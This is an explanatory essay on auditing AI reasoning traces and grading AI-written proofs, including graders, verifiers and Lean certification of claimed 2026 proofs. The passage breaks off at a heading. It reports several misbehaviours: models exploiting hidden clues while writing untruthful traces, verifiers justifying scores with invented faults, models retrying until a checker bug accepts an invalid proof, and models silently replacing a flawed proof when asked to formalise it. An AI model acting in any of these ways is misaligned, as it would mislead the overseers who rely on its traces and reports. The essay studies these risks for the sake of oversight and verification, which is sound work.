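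The recasting leaves out the choice of method. Someone with an unfamiliar problem has to decide how to represent it and what would count as progress, whereas Lu and colleagues selected their tasks because each has a standard procedure. Their definition would also penalise a model for repeating a calculation to check it, which many teachers would encourage. A model whose reasoning is sound may also break the format because the format is awkward for it. A good result shows that a model can carry out a known procedure accurately, but it is weak evidence about how the model reasons on questions with no known procedure.

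### The dispute over reading traces as reasoning

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University and an author of both the maze and the word-problem studies, thinks people should stop reading traces as reasoning. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the tokens a model writes before its answer may help it answer even if they don't mean the same thing to the model as to a reader. They cite the success of swapped traces and the fact that much reinforcement learning rewards only the answer. They also think showing users a plausible trace is dangerous. In an experiment by members of their group, people who saw traces or summaries became more willing to accept the model's answers, including wrong ones.

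They accept that some passages may well correspond to reasoning, since models learn from human writing, but they think the correspondence may be accidental and that users shouldn't rely on it. They exclude tool calls, which have effects outside the model, and don't object to research on how the tokens help the model itself. They recommend verifying an answer when people need to trust it. This is good advice for a maze, where anyone can follow the route, but it helps little when an auditor neither knows the answer nor has a way to test one.

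The practice they oppose is common. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought, another name for these traces, also treated it as a way to interpret the model. Critics often rely on hint tests, in which researchers add a hint to a question and, if it changes the model's answer, count the trace as faithful only if it mentions the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a trace can leave something out without being unfaithful, because the internal computation may not translate neatly into a step-by-step account.

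METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, responded to the hint tests with its own experiments. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) treats the trace as a scratchpad and examines whether it contains enough information for developers to monitor a model. METR gave three models competition-level mathematics problems that the models had failed ten times out of ten, along with clues that gave away the answers. Some clues stated the answer outright, while others required a calculation that the model could not do without writing it out. A model that then got the problem right had almost certainly used the clue.

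For the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", METR imagines a trace in which the model claims to have dreamed that it should multiply 8 by 2, and later adds 7. METR counts this trace as faithful in a relaxed sense because it shows every step by which the model used the clue, even though it is untruthful about where the numbers came from and does not solve the original problem. Of 21,272 traces where the clue required written work, METR found only three that plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue.

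METR also had OpenAI's o3 model judge whether a trace was a genuine solution or relied on a clue, without showing o3 the clue. It caught 99.3 per cent of the traces that used a clue and cleared 96.2 per cent of those that did not. It performed about as well when the clue was trivial and the model that wrote the trace often failed to mention it. This kind of audit doesn't need a reference path. A right answer without an adequate derivation may itself suggest that the model got the answer from somewhere else.

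That inference calls for some caution, because small models in the word-problem study often gave right answers with invalid traces when they had nothing to hide. False alarms would also outnumber correct detections if the behaviour were rare. If one trace in a thousand used a clue, then in 100,000 traces a detector with METR's error rates would correctly flag about 99 of the 100 that used one and wrongly flag about 3,800 others. METR also acknowledges that it instructed the models to use the clues, and that the traces without clues came from easier problems, so the detector may have responded partly to difficulty.

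Kambhampati and METR are partly answering different questions, because a trace can fail as a derivation and still reveal that a model is exploiting a clue. They disagree about monitoring. Valmeekam and colleagues think it unwise to depend on traces for safety in critical settings, while METR expects complex misbehaviour to show up in them. The maze and word-problem studies did not test a monitor. The swapped model's collapse on long word problems fits METR's view that models need the trace for complex tasks. But as Puduppully and colleagues point out, a trace can be necessary and still contain a wrong derivation.

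### From small models to frontier models

The small models learned from synthetic traces in a rigid notation. Frontier models first learn from large amounts of human writing, which may connect the words in their traces more closely to their usual meanings. Further training that rewards only the final answer may weaken that connection, as it did for one of the maze models. Puduppully and colleagues say that extrapolating directly to frontier models is unwarranted.

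Experiments with pretrained models only partly support the maze results. Valmeekam and colleagues trained the pretrained model Qwen3-8B on A* traces written in English. On one type of maze absent from this training, it found correct plans 99.3 per cent of the time after training on correct traces, 76.6 per cent after swapped traces and 78.2 per cent after plans alone. Correct traces led to better results than swapped ones on all five types of maze, and swapped traces led to worse results than plans alone on four. Valmeekam and colleagues call these results largely consistent with their earlier ones, but the benefit of swapped traces over plans alone mostly disappeared. They warn that the model may have learned to solve mazes before their experiment.

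Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, studied distillation, in which a smaller model learns from traces, often written by a larger model. They divided questions about a passage into two steps, classifying the question and finding the relevant fact, both of which a program could check. On a question about where a man worked during his time at a university, a small Qwen model found the right employer but misclassified the relation between the two jobs as "equal" instead of "during", so its trace was partly wrong. Correct traces led to correct answers on only 28 per cent of test problems, and training on deliberately incorrect traces did not consistently reduce accuracy.

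In the same study, 100 people rated four kinds of trace, with 25 people rating each kind. Small models trained on long traces from DeepSeek-R1 were the most accurate, but people rated those traces the least interpretable, at an average of 3.39 out of 5. The short, checkable traces were easier to understand, but models trained on them were less accurate. A developer who chooses traces for accuracy alone may therefore get a model that is harder to audit.

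The small-model experiments cannot show how often a frontier model gives a right answer with an invalid trace, or a wrong answer with a valid one. Measuring that would require a reliable way of knowing how the model reached its answer, on questions hard enough that it needs its trace. The difficulty, as METR notes, is that reading a model's trace is less useful in practice where researchers can easily establish what the model did internally.

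## What graders lose when the reference solution is removed

A program can check every line of a maze search or a computer-generated word problem. Written mathematical proofs rarely come with such a checker, and translating them into a language software can verify is difficult and error-prone, so researchers often rely on human graders. To test directly whether an auditor needs a reference path, researchers can give a language model the same proof with and without a reference solution and compare both scores with an expert's.

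Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, ran this test while developing a grader called ProofGrader. They took 145 problems from six competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and had OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each write a proof for every problem. Experts with competition experience scored the 435 proofs from 0 to 7. Forty-one per cent of the proofs had two or more scorers, whose scores were within one point 87.5 per cent of the time before they discussed disagreements.

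The experts worked with the official solution and a marking scheme, a list of what earns or loses marks on a particular problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes from the official solutions. The experts treated the schemes as a guide and could give full marks to a valid proof that used a different approach.

### One grader under four conditions

Ma and colleagues then had six models score the proofs with both aids, with only one, or with neither. The table gives the average distance from the expert score in points, with the bias in brackets. A positive bias means the model scored too generously on average.

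| Grader | Both | Marking scheme only | Reference only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 (−0.01) | 1.07 (−0.38) | 1.33 (+0.48) | 1.68 (+0.92) |
| GPT-5 | 1.06 (+0.30) | 1.02 (−0.18) | 1.40 (+0.80) | 1.71 (+1.03) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 (+0.63) | 1.14 (+0.15) | 1.91 (+1.29) | 2.11 (+1.50) |
| o4-mini | 1.37 (+0.76) | 1.23 (+0.31) | 1.50 (+0.95) | 1.91 (+1.57) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.36 (+0.73) | 1.30 (+0.42) | 2.74 (+2.45) | 2.84 (+2.58) |
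| GPT-4o | 2.20 (+1.82) | 1.83 (+1.00) | 2.37 (+1.89) | 3.00 (+2.61) |

Every model did worst with neither aid, and scored proofs too high. With both aids, o3 came within one point of the expert's score on 76.5 per cent of proofs, but with neither it did so on only 49.5 per cent. ProofGrader runs o3 five times with both aids and takes the median score, with an average error of 0.93 points.

The marking scheme helped much more than the reference solution did. Giving graders both increased the average error of every model except o3, compared with giving them the scheme alone. But Gemini had a reference solution when it wrote the scheme, so these results don't show that a grader can do without one. Only the last column of the table shows how graders perform without help from any solution.

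The comparison also favours the graders with a scheme, because the experts had used the same scheme to produce the scores that the graders were trying to match. Ma and colleagues measured this effect by giving o3 the reference solution with newly generated schemes instead. Its error rose from 0.96 to 1.16 with a scheme from Gemini and to 1.20 with one from o3. So between a quarter and a third of the benefit of having the reference and a scheme came from sharing the experts' scheme.

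For weaker proofs, a grader without aids may be less accurate than one who gives every proof zero. Ma and colleagues collected expert scores for two small models' proofs of 36 problems. The models averaged 0.92 and 0.78 points out of 7, so giving every proof zero would have produced an average error of about 0.85. As the grader, o3 had an error of 0.49 with both aids and 1.76 with neither.

### Fluent proofs with basic errors

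Without aids, o3 was worse at telling good proofs from bad ones, and its scores moved towards the middle. It over-scored proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points by 1.7 points on average, and it gave proofs that deserved 5 to 7 about 0.8 points less than it did with both aids.

One of the bad proofs was o3's own attempt at a problem from the 2022 Putnam competition for North American undergraduates. It relied on an inequality that fails when certain numbers are larger than 1. When o3 graded the proof with the reference solution and the grading scheme, it noticed the error and gave 1 point, but without either it called the proof essentially correct and gave 7. Ma and colleagues read the 20 proofs on which the two versions of the grader disagreed most, by at least 4 points, and found that 80 per cent of them combined sophisticated presentation with a fundamental logical error.

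In principle, a grader can use a counterexample to show that an inequality is false, without needing a reference. A reference makes the error easier to find, perhaps because the grader can see that the official proof doesn't use the inequality, or takes a harder route to avoid it. But a grader with a reference may still not look for the error. ProofGrader mistakenly gave high scores to some proofs that had the sections and lemmas it expected from the grading scheme but whose central claim was false. In one proof, DeepSeek-R1 claimed that an expression is never negative, although simple counterexamples exist, and ProofGrader treated the claim as a missing justification instead of a fatal error.

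ProofGrader also scored some proofs too low. When a model tries a wrong approach, abandons it and starts again, people mark the final argument, but ProofGrader sometimes marked a correct proof down heavily for errors in the abandoned attempt. Overall, it scored 10.8 per cent of proofs more than a point too high and 12.2 per cent more than a point too low.

These errors matter when developers use a grader to choose between proofs. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems and asked different graders to pick the best. ProofGrader's choices averaged 4.14 points, compared with 4.62 for always choosing the best proof and 2.48 for a grader that could only answer "correct" or "incorrect". The version of the grader without aids chose significantly worse proofs than the versions with a marking scheme.

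### Why progress is harder to judge than a finished proof

A problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) shows what a marking scheme adds. P is a polynomial of degree n with real coefficients, no repeated roots and a non-zero constant term. For some k smaller than n, every factor of P of degree k or less has a zero among its coefficients from the constant term up to the one for xᵏ. The task is to prove that P has a non-real root.

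The official solution assumes that all the roots are real and reduces the problem to the case n = k + 1. Removing each root in turn gives n polynomials, each with a zero coefficient. Their first and last coefficients can't be zero, which leaves n − 2 places for the zero, so two of the polynomials must have a zero in the same place. The product of their shared factors then has two consecutive zero coefficients, which is impossible for a polynomial whose roots are all real and distinct.

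The scheme gives 1 point for the reduction, 2 for the shared place, 2 for the consecutive zeros and 2 for proving that they are impossible. An attempt that stops after the shared place can get at most 3. Observing that none of the roots is zero earns no points, although the proof uses it. Someone who knows algebra can confirm that this observation and the shared place are both valid, but needs some idea of how the proof will end to know that the shared place deserves 2 points and the observation none.

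A finished proof can be judged line by line, because it is correct if every step follows and the last line is what the problem asked for. The value of an unfinished proof depends on how hard the missing part is and whether the chosen route can reach the end. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) add in *RefGrader* that a grader who has solved the problem one way may still be unable to complete a solution begun another way. A single reference doesn't necessarily solve this problem. The experts in Ma and colleagues' study complained that Gemini's schemes usually gave partial credit for steps along the official route. For one olympiad problem, the human-written scheme instead gave credit according to the strength of the bound a student proved, whatever the method.

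Mahdavi and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade its own solutions to 90 problems shortlisted for the IMO and various models' solutions to problems from the 2025 IMO and USAMO. Without a reference, it separated complete proofs from incomplete ones quite well, but it almost never gave fewer than 3 points out of 7, even to attempts that achieved nothing. Its average error on the 2025 problems was 2.32 points. Giving every solution the average human grade would have been more accurate, with an average error of 1.87 points.

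Their own grader, RefGrader, begins with solutions collected from the Art of Problem Solving (AoPS) forum, where people discuss competition problems. It works in five steps:

1. It sorts the reference solutions into groups that use similar approaches.
2. It picks the group closest to the solution it has to mark.
3. It breaks a reference from that group into main ideas and smaller steps.
4. It distributes 7 points among the main ideas.
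5. It looks for errors and for contradictions with the reference, and then awards the points.

In one version, the grader gives more points to ideas that are harder to think of. In another, it gives points for milestones, which are intermediate statements the solution must establish in the same or an equivalent form.

| Version of the grader | Error, 2025 problems | Error, IMO shortlist |
|---|---|---|
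| No reference | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| Closest reference, no marking scheme | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| Closest reference and basic scheme | 1.49 | 1.26 |
| Scheme weighted by difficulty of ideas | 1.33 | 1.19 |
| Scheme based on milestones | 1.26 | 1.20 |

As in Ma and colleagues' experiment, the reference alone helped only a little on the 2025 problems, and most of the improvement came from turning the reference into a scheme. Extra computation does not seem to explain the gain, because averaging repeated scores from the grader without a reference did not consistently help.

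Choosing the closest of several references works only if someone has already posted a similar approach, which is also a limit of STEPSTEM. RefGrader's fifth step is also risky when the closest reference is a poor match, because it treats a contradiction with the reference as proof that the solution is wrong at that point.

### Grading blind

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, repeated the comparison with newer models. The grader has both a reference solution and a marking scheme in their Full setting, and neither in their Blind setting. Their main test has 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USAMO. They made these by planting errors in correct solutions to lower the score by a chosen number of points.

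Ospanov and colleagues measure agreement by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and a score of about 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Two human experts reached 0.76. None of the 14 models reached 0.70 even in the Full setting, and the best Blind result was 0.53. Ospanov and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the grader having to solve the problem as well as mark the attempt.

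Averaged over the models, the two aids raised agreement by only 0.06 when each model took a majority vote of 16 attempts. The average is low partly because some smaller models, such as GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, did better without the aids. These models often failed to follow the reference solution and made things up. Reference solutions to olympiad problems are difficult, and a grader that can't understand one may grade worse with it.

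The design of Ospanov and colleagues' test probably makes a reference more useful than it would be elsewhere. Each flawed solution is an altered copy of a correct one, so a grader with the original can find the error by comparing the two. The test also contains no independent solutions that take other routes, which a grader with a reference is most likely to treat unfairly.

Training helped much less in the Blind setting than in the Full setting. Ospanov and colleagues trained two Qwen models on graded solutions with planted errors. In the Full setting, the smaller model's agreement rose from 0.02 to 0.35 and the larger one's from 0.36 to 0.47. In the Blind setting, the smaller model's agreement rose from 0.06 to 0.07 and the larger one's from −0.11 to 0.06. Before training, the larger model scored blind solutions 3.4 points too low on average, and afterward it scored them 0.2 points too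 high. It had learned roughly what grades to expect but still could not tell which solutions deserved higher grades. Both models ran without a reasoning phase, so models that reason before grading might have gained more.

Ospanov and colleagues' best grader, MABGrader, has a model argue for each of the eight possible grades and then rate how fair each argument is. Over 16 rounds, an algorithm chooses which grade to rate next, favouring those with high ratings so far and those with few ratings. In the Full setting, MABGrader raised Gemini 3 Pro Preview's agreement to 0.63, from 0.46 with ProofGrader's prompt and a majority vote.

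MABGrader can't run in the Blind setting, because both the arguments and the ratings refer to the reference proof. The MABGrader paper notes that most real applications, such as reviewing a new theorem, have no reference, and that writing a good marking scheme without one remains an open problem. It suggests that a future version could begin by outlining the proof it expects. That outline would serve as the reference, but it would be only as good as the grader's own attempt at the problem.

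### Judges that cannot answer the question

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had people label 1,200 model responses as correct or incorrect, then compared these labels with language models' verdicts. The models were much better at judging responses to questions they could answer themselves. A judge could agree well with people overall and still do badly on questions it couldn't answer, so high overall agreement doesn't show that a judge is reliable on hard problems.

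The olympiad results fit this pattern. Ma and colleagues found that on problems for which o3 had written a poor proof, its unaided scores were 1.4 points too generous on average. On problems it had solved well, it gave about 0.9 points less without aids than with them. But proofs for problems that o3 can't solve, including its own, also tend to be bad, and o3 over-scores bad proofs in general. These figures therefore don't separate the effect of being unable to solve the problem from the effect of marking a bad proof.

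Krumdick and colleagues recommend giving the judge a correct reference answer written by a person. In their experiments, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B agreed better with people when given high-quality references than the much stronger GPT-4o did with model-written ones. A model can write a reference for any question, but the reference will often be wrong on the questions where the judge needs help. A wrong reference can be worse than none, because it gives the judge a reason to reject a correct response.

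Marking schemes can pass on errors from the reference solution. When Ma and colleagues have a model write a scheme, they instruct it to treat the official solution as fully correct and not to criticise it. This is reasonable for the IMO, whose solutions many people have checked, but less so for solutions from a forum. For *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) took many of their training problems from AoPS and found substantial logical gaps in some reference proofs. They had GPT-5-Nano, a small model, remove the suspect proofs, partly by looking for comments in which other users had pointed out a mistake. They therefore needed a judge that could assess proofs without a reference before they had references they could trust.

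### Leaving room for other proofs

Like the judge in *ReProbe*, a proof grader can consult a reference without requiring the proof to match it. In their prompt, Ma and colleagues instruct the grader to prioritize the validity of the proof, then any constraints in the problem, then the marking scheme, and last the reference solution. The reference should serve as an anchor "for sufficiency, not exclusivity", meaning that its steps are enough to prove the result, but other steps may be enough too. If a proof uses a different method, the grader should find the steps that do the same job as those in the scheme and give them the same points.

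Deciding which steps are equivalent takes some ability. o3 had a lower average error with the flexible prompt (0.96) than with a strict one that required it to follow the scheme (1.10), but Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini did better with the strict prompt. Ma and colleagues suggest that the weaker graders give too much credit when they have to judge equivalence themselves.

Qu and colleagues adapted these prompts to train QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model that writes olympiad proofs. They compared five prompts on 438 human-graded solutions, using the open model GPT-OSS-20B as the grader. The strict prompt had the lowest error, 1.21, compared with 1.43 for the flexible one. They measured each score relative to the average for the same problem, so being equally generous to every solution would not have increased a grader's error.

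Their strict prompt keeps the phrase about sufficiency and exclusivity and the instruction to match an alternative method's steps to the scheme, although the grader receives no reference solution. Ma and colleagues tell the grader not to penalise a proof for omitting a step that its method doesn't need, but the strict prompt requires an automatic penalty for omitted steps, so a valid proof by another route could lose marks. The prompt's better average doesn't rule this out, since it covers all the solutions and unusual routes may be rare.

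Qu and colleagues also tried giving the grader a reference solution alongside the scheme. The error rose slightly for all three graders they tested (from 1.19 to 1.26 for the one they chose), and they left the reference out. In this test, they measured error against Gemini 3 Pro's grades, not human ones. The result agrees with Ma and colleagues' finding that most graders do no better with both aids than with the scheme alone.

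### Training a verifier without reference solutions

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a verifier that sees only a problem, a proof and general marking instructions, with no problem-specific aids (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeekMath-V2*). The verifier lists the faults it finds and gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal error or a critical gap. This scale largely avoids the problem of judging progress, because an attempt that is halfway to a solution and one that has achieved nothing can both get 0.

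To train the verifier, experts first scored a sample of model-written proofs of competition problems. The verifier then learned to predict their scores through reinforcement learning. If the expert's score is s and the verifier's is s′, the reward is 1 − |s′ − s|. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof the expert scored 0 therefore receives a reward of 0.5.

Under this reward, a verifier could correctly give a bad proof 0, justify the score with faults that don't exist, and still receive the full reward. So the researchers had experts rate the verifier's criticisms as well, and used the ratings to train a second model, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the alleged faults are really in the proof and whether they justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score backed by criticisms rated 0.4 earns 0.4 instead of 1. The average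 rating of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores remained as accurate as before. However, the ratings came from the meta-verifier itself, so part of the rise may reflect the verifier learning to write criticisms that the meta-verifier rates highly, even if they are no more accurate.

The verifier's scores then serve as the reward for training a model that writes proofs. This model must also assess its own proof, and it receives a higher reward for an accurate assessment than for claiming that a flawed proof is correct. As it improves, the faults in its proofs become harder to find, so the verifier needs new examples to keep finding them.

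The researchers label these new proofs mostly by machine. The verifier examines each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks every report of a fault. If enough reports that give the lowest score pass this check, the proof receives that score. If no report of a fault passes, the proof receives 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. The researchers say the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks.

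No step in this loop requires a reference solution, but people still provide the first scores, rate criticisms, judge the difficult cases in earlier rounds and check quality. Qu and colleagues say that needing human judgement at several stages is one reason the method is hard to reproduce. The verifier learns from these examples of good marking and can apply what it learns to problems that nobody has solved. The method is weakest where both models miss the same kind of error. A false proof with such an error would get a score of 1, and the verifier would then learn that the error is acceptable.

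Qu and colleagues' experiments give some idea of how useful marking without a reference can be. They had QED-Nano follow DeepSeek's procedure for difficult problems, in which a model writes several proofs, marks each one repeatedly without a reference, and uses its criticisms to improve the best. QED-Nano's score on a set of olympiad proof problems rose from 40 to 54 per cent, but it used 17 times as many tokens, and some of the gain may have come from the additional attempts. On problems that ask only for a final answer, the same procedure reduced its accuracy from 66.3 to 58.3 per cent. Because the model was prompted to insist on rigour, it rejected correct answers with informal derivations and replaced them with ones that looked more rigorous but were more often wrong.

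## Checking each step against formal rules

People and models who grade informal proofs have to judge whether each step follows, and fluent writing can mislead them. A proof checker checks each step mechanically. Lean, the checker used for three prominent mathematical claims of 2026, accepts or rejects a proof without a reference solution or a marking scheme. But someone must first write the theorem and the proof in Lean's language, and Lean checks only that formal version.

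### How Lean decides

According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Microsoft developed Lean in the early 2010s to verify that software works as intended, and its use soon spread to mathematics. The user writes a theorem as a precise statement and a proof as an expression meant to establish it. A theorem of the form "if A, then B" works like a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. A small program called the kernel checks that each theorem used in the expression receives exactly the proofs it needs and that the whole expression proves the stated theorem.

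Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean, contains a theorem that (a × c)/(b × c) equals a/b whenever c is not zero. A proof that 16/64 = 1/4 could use this theorem once with c = 16 or four times with c = 2, and the kernel would accept either. The kernel would reject a proof that struck out the sixes, because no theorem in the library justifies that step. Nobody could add one, because the rule is false for 16/65.

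This procedure doesn't refer to any path that the proof should follow, although people who write formal proofs often want one. Volunteers working on the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer as numbers grow, used a "blueprint". The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes it as a map of the proof that shows every statement and how the statements depend on one another. The blueprint helps contributors choose what to prove next, but the kernel doesn't use it.

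Whoever writes the proof doesn't have to be reliable, because Lean's kernel checks the proof whatever its source. Lean users routinely let search programs fill in the details, and a language model can write the whole proof. The kernel can have bugs, and Lean's has had some, so programmers have written versions of it in several languages. A bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another. This precaution matters more when a model writes the proof, because a model that keeps trying until the checker accepts could produce an invalid proof that passes because of a bug.

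An auditor learns more when Lean's kernel accepts a proof than when it rejects one. Acceptance means the stated theorem follows from Lean's axioms. When the kernel rejects a proof, the code doesn't prove the theorem, but the informal argument behind it may still be sound. For example, the writer may have left out a detail that any mathematician would fill in.

### What the kernel leaves to people

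An auditor first has to find out what the proof assumes. Mathlib relies on three standard axioms, but a Lean file can declare others. A file that declared a famous conjecture as an axiom could "prove" it in one line. The word "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, and Lean still accepts results that depend on it. Some commands also rely on the compiler for part of the checking, so the auditor has to trust more software. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a post on noze's company blog, explains that a single command lists the axioms behind a theorem, so extra ones are easy to find.

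A person has to decide whether the formal statement means what it is supposed to mean. If someone types 16 / 65 = 1 / 5 into Lean without specifying the type of number, Lean treats the numbers as natural numbers and discards the remainder when dividing. Both sides are then 0, so the kernel accepts a proof of the equation, even though it is an example of striking out digits and getting a wrong answer. If the user specifies rational numbers, the statement is false and has no proof.

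Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a subtler example in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*. A textbook defines n as the least natural number for which x₁ + x₂ = n has no solution in the natural numbers, including 0. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is correct, but r is undefined because no such n exists; x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is always a solution. A Lean version of the passage can still compile. Mathlib's function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so the code sets n to 0 and r to 1 without any warning.

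Such errors can affect whole libraries. In the spring of 2026, Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who then read the code. Jack McCarthy looked at a book for which Meta reported that 56 per cent of the target statements had a formal version, and he could not find a formal version without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that in algebraic geometry the project had proved only what Mathlib already contained. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness mainly with other AI models. The users' comments come from a discussion forum, not a systematic audit, but these users had read the statements, and the kernel can't check whether a statement matches the textbook.

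### Seventeen million lines and one short statement

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude, the company's model. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, states that the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Alpöge released a four-page note and a Lean library rather than a conventional paper. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives the library's size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files.

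Press reports conflict on whether outsiders had checked the formal statement because some were published before the check and others after it. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* appeared on the day of the release, before the check. A day later, the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative jointly certified that "both the statement and the proof" are correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools had confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the Riemann hypothesis as formalized in Mathlib.

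The match is strong evidence because the formal statement is older than the proof, so nobody could have shaped it to suit Alpöge's argument. The statement comes from the project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025). The same project proved Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which gives some reassurance about the underlying definitions, since a badly defined function would probably have interfered with that proof.

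Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a record of his own checks. He compiled every file and confirmed that the proof uses only the three standard axioms. Two separately written checkers, nanoda and con-leche, accepted the exported proof in about 28 and 3 minutes respectively. A third, lean4lean, stopped on five of the files when it reached a limit on computing steps, and accepted them after he raised the limit. Sutherland also tested whether the proof could be used to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, which helps check the statement as well as the proof.

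The certifiers also guarded against an attack on the checker by running their checks on an inert export of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. They also report that two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Two further runs of Lean's official kernel were unfinished on 22 November, but that kernel had already accepted every file separately.

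It is hard to see what more anyone could do to establish that the theorem is true, but even its author, Alpöge, doesn't fully understand why it is. He wrote that he was presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". HeadTopics reports that he set the direction of the research, while Claude proposed important ideas and brought in methods from outside his field that he doesn't fully understand. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" and added that no human understands it yet.

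The Clay Institute's prize rules require that a solution appear in a qualifying publication, that at least two years pass, and that mathematicians generally accept it. In December the institute had not decided whether to award the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules predate AI.

### Certifying the wrong theorem

Mathematicians agreed on a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis without having a proof of it. Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework physicists use to describe the basic forces of nature, shows what can happen when people disagree about what a proof has to establish. One of the Millennium Prize Problems is to prove that the theory exists, in a precise mathematical sense, and that it has a "mass gap", which roughly means that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero.

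On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence part of the Yang-Mills prize problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists considered it. In November the committee released the Lean code with an assessment. The next day, Peter Woit of Columbia University objected in a blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, that the code proves only "weak existence". Such a proof shows that a sequence of approximations has a limit, but not that the limit has the properties the theory needs. The official description of the prize problem excludes weak existence unless the solver establishes such properties by other means.

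Woit quotes the exclusion from the official text, though he is a hostile critic and OpenAI had claimed only that the result was part of the prize problem. To settle whether the exclusion applies, someone has to compare the formal theorem with the question mathematicians asked, because running the kernel again won't settle it.

### A written proof and a different formal one

Alpöge published only a formal proof. Two months earlier, OpenAI had published a written proof and a Lean proof together, so outsiders could compare the two.

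The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the Millennium Prize Problem is whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), dated 8 September, says that it can, because a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. Proving any one of four official statements counts as an answer, and this result establishes two of them, C and D. The system that found it ran about 10,000 agents at once for 88 hours. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours writing and checking the Lean version of the proof.

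The written proof is 166 pages long. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* reports that Gregory Eyink, a mathematical physicist at Johns Hopkins University, doubted in September that any person had completely verified it. Mathematicians' confidence in the result came from the Lean check, according to Quanta Magazine. OpenAI describes the Lean code as a formalisation of the paper's results, so readers could easily assume that the kernel had in effect checked the paper.

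Bastounis and colleagues show that this assumption is wrong. A model can translate a written proof faithfully, definition by definition and step by step, or it can use the written proof as a hint while it looks for any Lean proof of the same theorem. The kernel can confirm that the model has found a proof, but not that the proof is a faithful translation.

Their simplest example concerns p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. The claim is that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1, which is true. The written proof says that −1 is a double root and 1 a single root, so that

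p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)²,

and that both factors are non-negative on the stated range. Setting x = 0 exposes two errors. The polynomial equals 1 there, whereas the supposed factorisation gives −1, and the factor x − 1 is negative. The correct factorisation is

p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1),

which proves the claim at once, because a square is never negative and x + 1 is not negative when x is at least −1.

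Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the wrong proof and asked it to write the argument in Lean so that it compiled. The model found the correct multiplicities and returned a valid Lean proof. A user who saw only that the Lean version compiled might conclude that the original argument was sound. Similarly, a model asked to formalise the trace that deletes the sixes from 16/64 could return a proof that divides the numerator and denominator by 16. The Lean kernel would accept this proof even though deleting the sixes is invalid.

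### Four derivatives or five

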